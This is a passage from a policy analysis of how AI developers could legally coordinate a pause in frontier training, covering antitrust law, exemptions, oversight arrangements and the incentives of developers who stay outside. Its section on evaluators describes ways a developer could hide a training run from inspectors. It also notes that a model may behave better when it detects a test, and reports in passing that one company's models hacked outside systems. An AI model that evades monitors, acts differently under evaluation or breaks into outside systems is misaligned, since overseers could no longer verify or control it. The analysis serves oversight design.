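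A pledge brokered by the government has a similar weakness. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their program to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity because they had not used the approval procedure Congress had provided. If the White House asked developers to pause and they agreed, the administration would be unlikely to prosecute them, but their customers could still sue.

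### Why obeying a statute is not a conspiracy

A developer that stops to comply with a statute has not made an agreement with its rivals. Each company has its own legal duty to stop, even if the others refuse. Companies may also lobby together for such a law. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, asking the government for legislation does not violate the Sherman Act, even when the aim is to hurt competitors.

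This protection depends on the law compelling the halt. If Congress only allowed developers to negotiate a pause among themselves, they would also need an antitrust exemption. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction for state laws in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), when it refused to protect a wine-pricing scheme in which the state enforced prices set by private companies but did not review them. Developers under a legislated pause could still break antitrust law by agreeing to something the statute did not require, such as extending the pause or keeping the prices of existing models high.

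### The request for an exemption

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 24-year-old guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into whether to issue new guidance, with comments due by 24 April (Abbott, 2026, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*). Several submissions asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety.

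Even a return to the old guidelines would not have helped a pause much. Their "safety zone" covered joint research only when at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. An effective pause would have to include those other efforts, so it would fall outside the zone.

Officials were already wary of anything that might reduce competition between the labs. In March, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, called it a blessing to have "at least five frontier AI labs" whose models kept overtaking one another (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). Baasch was arguing against antitrust intervention, but a pause would suspend the rivalry he praised. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI giant without companies "running afoul of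 information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

In the September essay on pacing, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between labs, or at least to enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption and new regulation at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His remark was still the first public sign of how the administration saw the request.

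The companies kept trying, approaching both Congress and federal regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat, in business jargon, is a barrier that protects an established company from challengers. Law360 describes the request as a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That goes much further than a waiver for conversations, since permission to discuss test results would not by itself permit developers to agree to stop.

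### The September class action

On 18 September four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, seeking to represent a nationwide class of subscribers. Their central claim is that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown and thereby reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say the coordination took place largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

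The plaintiffs will have difficulty showing an agreement, because the endorsements made no specific promises. But *Interstate Circuit* shows that a public invitation and later conduct can be enough without a signed contract. The plaintiffs could cite Anthropic's later training delay as evidence that the plan took effect, although Anthropic could answer that it acted alone. A developer that pauses by itself after such an exchange may therefore face more legal risk than Felstead's ranking implies.

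The plaintiffs would also have to prove that they lost something, by showing that better models would otherwise have reached subscribers sooner.

Coverage from September describes a newly filed case and reports no ruling. The four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers only if a judge certified the class, and the companies can ask the court to dismiss the claims before then. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal messages about pacing, which might deter further talks whatever the final judgment.

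### Possible protections

Developers could seek protection under existing law or ask Congress for more.

| Protection | Who must act | What developers would gain | Main weakness for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department | A statement of whether it intends to sue | It does not bind private plaintiffs or states |
| Research venture notification | The developers, by notifying the Justice Department and FTC | The rule of reason and a limit on damages | The law excludes restrictions on supplying products |
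| New statutory exemption | Congress | A defense against antitrust claims | Its value depends on its conditions |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The president | A defense against antitrust claims | It must serve national defense |

Developers can already request a business review letter from the Justice Department, which may answer that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Even after a favorable answer, the department can still decide to sue later. Felstead suggests that labs have not asked because a refusal to answer would increase the uncertainty and might invite an investigation.

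Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the antitrust agencies are liable only for actual losses. Joint safety testing would probably qualify, but a pause might not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of products. Felstead proposes amending the act to cover safety pauses that developers agree to through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

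Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a more direct exemption as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Congressional Record, 13 July 2026). The amendment would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate delays in, or limits on, AI training, testing, use or release. The delay would have to address a listed risk, such as weapons development, loss of human control, or AI that dangerously improves itself. Before any delay, the companies would have to notify the attorney general of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

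The attorney general would receive notice but would have no power under the amendment to approve or reject the plan. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk, so they could still face a long lawsuit before the exemption helped them. The exemption protects an exchange of "information or assistance" for coordinating a delay. A plaintiff could argue that this covers the discussions but not a binding promise to stop, although the reference to a "proposed coordinated delay" suggests that the promise is covered too.

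The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, so senators can still consider it later. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can consult industry and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defense. Companies that carry out such an agreement gain a defense against antitrust liability. The federal government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase supply, so to use the same power for a pause, the president would have to decide that reducing AI development contributes to the national defense. This would not require a new statute, but it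 would require the president's participation. Huamani reported that President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

### The case against an exemption

Ferguson objects to combining regulation with immunity. Regulation can keep new companies out, and an exemption lets the established ones stop competing with one another, so together they could protect incumbents from both new and existing rivals. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption to such powerful companies, because they could use it to collude. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". This is a specific version of the wider charge that labs support rules to hurt their rivals.

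Whether an exemption is needed is also disputed. Altman saw no reason to wait for one. Felstead wants clearer protection but accepts that most collaboration on safety would probably survive under the rule of reason. The case for new immunity is weak for joint testing and incident reports, and much stronger for a coordinated pause. But a pause also reduces competition more than any other form of cooperation, which gives lawmakers their strongest reason to refuse an exemption.

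Supporters reply that legal uncertainty deters useful cooperation even when the companies would eventually win in court. A March 2026 essay in Lawfare proposes safe harbors for safety collaboration, modeled partly on an existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Felstead rejects a broad exemption and wants conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. Such conditions answer the objection to a broad exemption fairly well, since a court could still punish companies that discussed prices or divided up customers. They answer Ferguson less well, because even an honest pause would protect the leading companies from competition with one another while it lasted. A short time limit and a government power to end the pause would reduce that protection, but the Schiff-Banks amendment includes neither.

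### European competition law

A US exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit production, technical development or investment. The European Commission applied it to technical development in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

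That agreement held back a safety-related technology, whereas an AI pause would be meant to give safety work time to catch up. The difference could matter under Article 101(3), which allows a restrictive agreement if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. The last condition is hard to meet when a pause includes every leading developer. The EU also exempts some categories of joint research in advance, but those rules suit agreements to do research together better than agreements not to do it. As in the United States, companies do not infringe the prohibition when legislation leaves them no choice.

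### Legal challenges to a statutory pause

No federal pause statute is in force, so the likely legal challenges to one must be inferred from rulings on other subjects. Congress almost certainly has the power to regulate frontier AI as interstate commerce. A challenger would more plausibly argue that a particular statute violated individual rights or gave too much power to an agency or a private body.

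The strength of a free speech claim would depend on which activity the law stopped. A limit on large training runs regulates the use of computers, and courts often uphold laws that affect speech only incidentally if they serve an important interest and do not burden speech much more than necessary. A ban on releasing open-weight models is closer to a ban on publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though it did not decide whether model weights count as code. The part of Alaga and Schuett's scheme that stops developers from publishing related research would be the most vulnerable to a challenge, because courts are especially hostile to laws that block publication in advance. National security concerns would help the government defend a pause. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that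 threatened to shut down a platform with 170 million American users, largely because it deferred to Congress's judgment about the danger from China.

Developers might also argue that a pause takes their property without compensation, since it could leave expensive data centers underused. The closest precedent is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), where the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts instead weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Developers could still sell their existing models during a training pause, which weakens their claim. The Court suggested that moratoria of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, so a statute with a fixed end date would be legally safer than an open-ended one. A successful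 claim would normally bring compensation rather than end the pause.

Due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it prohibits. A statute that told developers to stop work on models "similar" to a dangerous one, without defining similarity, would invite a vagueness challenge, especially if it carried criminal penalties. Due process can also entitle a company to a hearing when the government acts against it individually. *The Captured Exception*, a critical commentary by harmoniousdiscourse, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic switched off two new models worldwide within hours of receiving a one-page letter from the Secretary of Commerce, without a prior hearing. That case involved an executive-branch order to one company rather than a pause statute, but it illustrates the problem.

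A regulator would need clear authority from Congress to order a halt. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an agency claim a power of great economic and political importance based on vague statutory language. An agency that tried to halt frontier training under a general law on product safety or trade would face the same objection. Congress could avoid it by writing into the statute what triggers a halt, which activities it covers and what conditions must be met to lift it.

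Congress would also have to be careful about giving the decision to private evaluators or the developers themselves. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set binding labor terms for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted a private body's role in running a telecommunications fund because the FCC kept the final say. A pause statute could probably use an independent auditor's test results if a government agency kept the final say, but turning the leading labs' own agreement into law would be riskier.

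Even a weak legal challenge could matter if a judge suspended the law while the case continued. Companies that supported the pause would have little reason to sue, but a single unwilling developer could do so. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges have generally had to limit such orders to what the plaintiffs need. The order might therefore exempt only the developer that sued, allowing it to resume training while its rivals remained bound.

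## Who sets the terms, checks compliance and punishes breaches

A pause needs people to define its trigger, decide whether the trigger has occurred, check that the work has stopped, penalize developers that carry on, and declare the pause over. An agreement, a brokered pledge and a statute give these jobs to different people. No arrangement in force in December 2026 covers all five jobs, but parts of each already exist: evaluators working inside two companies, a White House accord, an executive order, several bills and two state laws.

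### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers that agree on a pause can choose its trigger fairly easily, but checking compliance is harder. Evaluators embedded at a developer could confirm a halt without revealing the developer's research to rivals.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The company compared these staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

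In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their overseers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication. Four specialist groups may examine their subjects more deeply than one general inspector could. But if none of the four scopes covers how OpenAI uses its computers, the groups cannot confirm that training has stopped.

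Neither company created these posts to police a pause, but an evaluator who could read the cluster schedules and question the people who run the clusters would probably notice a very large hidden training run. Such a run occupies much of a company's computing power for weeks or months and needs a team of engineers to keep it going.

A smaller training run could go undetected if evaluators cannot account for every chip. If a developer has 500,000 chips and its evaluators can explain what 95% of them are doing, 25,000 remain unexplained. If each of those can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and works at 40% of capacity, together they would reach 10²⁶ operations in 116 days. California law treats a model trained with more than that as a frontier model. The largest runs of 2026 probably use much more computing power, so the hidden model would not be ahead of others through size alone. The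 developer could still use it to test methods for use after the pause.

A developer could also rent chips through a subsidiary, and evaluators who couldn't see contracts and payments would miss them. It could also disguise reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, because much of the computation resembles ordinary use of the model. An evaluator would have to check whether the company was updating the model's parameters afterwards. Even the promised employee-like access is limited, because companies often keep sensitive projects from most of their employees.

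Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. That seems right for large training runs, but it is much less certain for a small team looking for better algorithms, because such a team may need few chips and leave little trace outside its own files.

The right to redact could also hide a breach of a pause. The existence, size and timing of a training run are commercially sensitive, so a rule meant to protect trade secrets might cover the facts that other developers need to know. Delays in publication would give a defector more time before its rivals could respond. A pause agreement could address both problems by requiring every evaluator to publish, on a fixed date, a one-line statement of whether the company had complied, which the company could not edit or postpone.

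Evaluators can report a breach but cannot stop one. To punish it, developers would have to rely on contractual penalties, which a court might refuse to enforce, or on damage to the defector's reputation. Amodei thinks a company's reputation among recruits strongly influences its behavior. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. This pressure works best on practices that outsiders can see, so it would help spread the use of embedded evaluators across the industry but could not punish a breach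 that nobody had found.

The parties are most likely to disagree over lifting the pause. If every developer must consent, the most cautious can keep the others from resuming indefinitely, and one that has fallen behind can demand something in return for its vote. If a majority is enough, the companies most eager to resume may outvote the one whose model failed its tests. Giving the decision to an outside auditor avoids both problems, but only if the developers cannot dismiss the auditor for a decision they dislike.

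### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, not specifically for systems that surpass human beings. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

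The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
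4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everybody involved and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of this requires them to stop or slow down. Under the accord, a company could discover a serious danger, report it to its board and continue training while it worked on a fix.

If the same companies pledged to pause, the third layer would be the most useful part to build on, because an external auditor already examining the controls could also examine the computing records. But under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's own board. Rivals would learn of a breach only if the board or the auditor made it public, and the government would know no more than they did unless the companies chose to inform it.

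The accord sets no penalty for a breach and creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu also notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's first two layers depend on executives listening to such warnings.

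A company that broke a pledge might still face some legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. To act against a broken pledge to pause, it would have to show that the pledge was likely to affect customers' decisions. That would be easier to show for a promise about the safety of a product on sale than for one about a training run that customers never see.

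The White House has since expanded these arrangements but has not added a penalty. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The White House and leading companies also released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the commitment as voluntary and as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

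### Executive Order 14409

An earlier executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, gives the government a more definite role, though only before release. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models qualify.

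Developers can volunteer to have a model assessed. If the model qualifies, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners. LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, notes that the previous draft of the order allowed 90 days of government access.

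The procedure resembles a short pause on release. It has a trigger (the secret score), a decision-maker (the NSA director), a form of inspection and an end date. But a developer can keep training the model and using it internally during the 30 days, and may then release it whatever the government has found. The order expressly gives agencies no authority to create a mandatory license. The test measures only cyber capabilities, so risks from biological weapons and loss of human control do not trigger the procedure.

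The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Outsiders therefore cannot see whether the agencies hold rival companies to the same standard.

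Another objection is that one agency has too many of these jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes having the NSA director help to set the standard and then apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. The centers' advantage over auditors paid by AI developers is that they do not depend on the developers' money.

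On paper, a company loses nothing by ignoring the order. But two episodes in the summer of 2026 suggest that companies were under some pressure to accept voluntary review. In June, the government used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two models, Fable and Mythos. OpenAI then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had certainly noticed how Anthropic was treated.

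That account of OpenAI's motives is a reasonable inference. If it is right, a brokered pledge can carry an unwritten penalty when the government has other powers over the companies that signed. Such a penalty could be larger than any fine in current AI law. But it would be a poor way to enforce a pause, because officials could use it against a company they disliked for other reasons, or spare one they favored. A developer that could not predict the penalty would have less reason to believe that its rivals feared it. Export controls also do nothing about a training run that officials have not discovered.

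### Bills before Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the strictest proposal on 23 September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Some breaches could carry prison sentences of up to 20 years.

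The law itself triggers this pause, regardless of test results, so the start is hard to dispute and developers cannot postpone it by running weaker tests. The permanent ban is harder to apply. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. AI already exceeds most people at many intellectual tasks, so a prosecutor would need to know which abilities count and whom to compare the system with.

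Prison sentences could deter executives who regard a fine as a business expense, since the company cannot serve a sentence for them. Executives would also have to rely on the silence of every engineer on a secret training run, and some might talk. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the bill, and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence.

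The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree even on milder rules. Two other federal proposals focus on testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program, and it would fine violators at least $1 million a day. A daily fine has the advantage of growing with the length of the breach. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 was still a discussion draft when the Congressional Research Service described it in July. It would set rules for transparency, risk assessment and security testing.

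Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. No member of Congress had introduced it when Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than legislation already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

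A month later, Amodei's second essay on pacing outlined stronger legislation. It should have at least five elements:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. They test the models and submit to audits.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Developers pace the frontier.

The essay is an outline by one company's chief executive and has no legal status. Its fifth principle would bar a developer above the set capability level from proceeding until its safeguards are good enough, whereas the leaked draft would let a developer proceed unless the government persuades a judge to intervene. When the evidence is unclear, which will be often, work would therefore stop under the essay's principle but continue under the draft.

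The two texts also differ on state law. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the essay calls for federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. It also says a company should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it has complied with every AI statute. Liability would provide a penalty for breaches that regulators missed, but only after someone had been hurt.

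The speed limit would require a new kind of inspection. Anthropic already keeps new frontier models away from research on more capable ones for 14 days, and a law could impose a similar wait on all developers. Inspectors would need records of which teams used the model and what they asked it to do. Counting chips would not be enough, because the rule would forbid using an existing model for a particular purpose. In a company where AI writes most of the code, an inspector would also have to decide whether repairing an ordinary software tool counts as helping to build the next model.

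### What California and New York can punish

California and New York have both enacted frontier AI laws. Neither law lets the state order a pause, but California's could help the state enforce one that a developer had promised.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its stricter duties apply to frontier model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

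If a developer promised in its framework to stop training when a model failed a certain test, and then carried on, it would break the state law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks. The state could therefore enforce a promise the developer had made unilaterally. But the developer could change the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Several developers could add the same promise to their frameworks, but each could remove it without the others' consent.

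New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's first version allowed penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million. It also would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the closest thing in the bill to a power to halt. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that lowered the penalties and removed the bar on release.

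These sums are too small to deter a leading company from breaking a pause. Basu reported in September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, which is at least 30,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The laws are more useful as a source of information, since they require companies to tell officials things they might otherwise keep private. Their effects will depend heavily on how the states implement them. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, Fortune reported.

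### Whether an agency could judge when to lift a pause

A government can stop a model quickly, as the export controls on Anthropic showed. Deciding that work can safely resume is harder, because the responsible agency has to find evidence that resuming will not cause harm.

One dangerous test result may be enough to start a pause, but harmless results cannot prove that the danger has gone. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day for a model answering a million daily requests. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when it detects a test. An agency would therefore need staff who can examine how a model works and how its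 developer trained it, as well as staff who can run tests.

Recruiting and keeping qualified examiners may be harder for the government than creating enough posts. If each of five leading companies had as many resident examiners as METR has at Anthropic, the government would need 30. It would have to recruit them from the small group of specialists whom the companies also want, and keep them through changes of political leadership. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already has agreements to test models before release, shows the difficulty. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as CAISI's director after four days.

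The Congressional Research Service found that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing funds and does not make clear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as building the cyber tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centers that already have secure facilities and technical staff under contract to the Pentagon. These would help, but the federation accepts that adding them to the process would take more time, and their experience is mainly in security. An agency judging whether a pause could end might also have to assess a model's alignment, and the most experienced alignment researchers often work for the companies under review.

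The evidence is mixed on whether an agency could move fast enough. The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design their tests and voluntary framework, and they seem to have finished within days of the deadline. But officials wrote that voluntary scheme in secret, while a binding rule normally requires a published draft, a public comment period and reasons that will survive in court. When the Government Accountability Office examined sixteen federal rules in 2009, it found that agencies had taken about four years on average to complete them. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the pause would last until a department that does not yet exist had completed some version of this process. Congress could shorten the process by setting deadlines or allowing emergency rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal modeled partly on the oversight of nuclear plants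 and large banks, would give federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

Because delays are likely, a statute should specify whether a developer may proceed if the agency has not decided by the deadline. Under American law, a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, however long that takes. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually 30 days at first, but may then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or sue. An understaffed agency would prolong a pause under the drug rule, even if it never found a danger. Under the merger rule, a developer could benefit from overwhelming the agency with documents and waiting for the deadline to pass. The drug rule fits the purpose of a pause better, provided that Congress pays for enough staff and gives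 developers a way to challenge unreasonable delay.

The following table compares the five steps under each source of a halt, using existing arrangements and current proposals.

| Step | Agreement | Brokered pledge | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A test result or date that the developers choose | None in the accord; a secret cyber score in Executive Order 14409 | Enactment in the Sanders-Casar bill; a set capability level in Amodei's outline |
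| Decision to start | The developers or their auditor | Each company, though the NSA director decides which models the order covers | Congress, an agency or a court |
| Inspection | Embedded evaluators, within the access each company grants | External auditors who report to the company's board; up to 30 days of government access before release | Examiners with a legal right to enter and see records, if Congress grants it |
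| Sanction | Bad publicity, or contractual penalties that courts may not enforce | None in the text; possible pressure through export controls and other powers | Fines, or up to 20 years in prison under the Sanders-Casar bill |
| Lifting | The developers together, or their auditor | Each company; under the order, after 30 days at most | An agency, by issuing rules or approving the safeguards |

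## How developers outside the pause respond

Developers outside a pause can keep training. If they catch up, the developers that paused will want to start again, so a pause can fail even when every member complies.

### What outsiders gain

An outsider gains time first of all. It may also gain customers, staff and computing power, depending on which activity the others have stopped.

When OpenAI stopped training its newest models in September 2026, it kept running ChatGPT and selling its models to other companies, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Customers of a company that pauses training have a reason to leave only when a developer outside the pause offers something better. A company that halts releases loses revenue sooner, because it already has a better model that it cannot sell.

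Researchers whose experiments are on hold may join a company that is still running similar ones, or start their own. Some leave to start companies even without a pause. In August, Jeff Dean and several senior researchers left Google, where Dean had worked for nearly 27 years, the newspaper Yicai noted in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026). A company founded this way would not be bound by a promise its founders' old employer had made.

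Computing power is the least certain gain for outside developers. If a paused lab gave up rented chips, they could train more cheaply. But labs are short of chips and may prefer to keep them. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its Astra model was straining its capacity. A company in that position could use idle training chips to serve customers. It would also need some of them for safeguards. Liu reported that OpenAI estimates its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

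### Why partial agreements tend to be small or shallow

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels. *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin, Gabszewicz and colleagues, 1983) studies a cartel that holds back output to raise the price, while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. In this model, an outsider always earns more than a member. A cartel is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. With a finite number of firms, some stable cartel always exists, though it may leave out much of the industry. If each firm is so small that its departure does not change the price, every member gains by leaving.

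Barrett (1994) applied this test to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. A simple version of the model can be applied to AI, with five developers who can each slow down by some number of units. Every unit lowers the risk and is worth 1 to each of the five, whoever contributes it. A developer that slows by q units loses q²/2, so each further unit brings a larger loss. A developer acting alone slows by 1 unit. In a group of k developers that maximizes its joint payoff, each member slows by k units, because the group counts the benefit to all its members.

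| Developers in the agreement | Slowing by each member | Total slowing | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | – |

Each of the five developers gets a payoff of 12.5 if all cooperate, but one that leaves gets 16.5 if the other four keep cooperating. One of the remaining four can then raise its payoff from 9 to 10.5 by leaving too. Once three remain, a member gains nothing by leaving, so the group is stable. In this version of the model, the largest stable group is three, however many developers there are. Under other assumptions, Barrett found that a treaty could keep many members, but only when cooperation achieved little more than the countries would have achieved without it.

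A less demanding promise can keep more developers in the pause. Suppose each group slows by only 60% of the amount that would be best for its members. If all five developers join, each slows by 3 units and gets a payoff of 10.5. If one leaves, the other four slow by only 2.4 units each and the one that left gets 10.1, so it does better to stay. With all five in, total slowing is 15 units, which is more than the 11 from the group of three but well below the 25 that all five would achieve by slowing the full amount.

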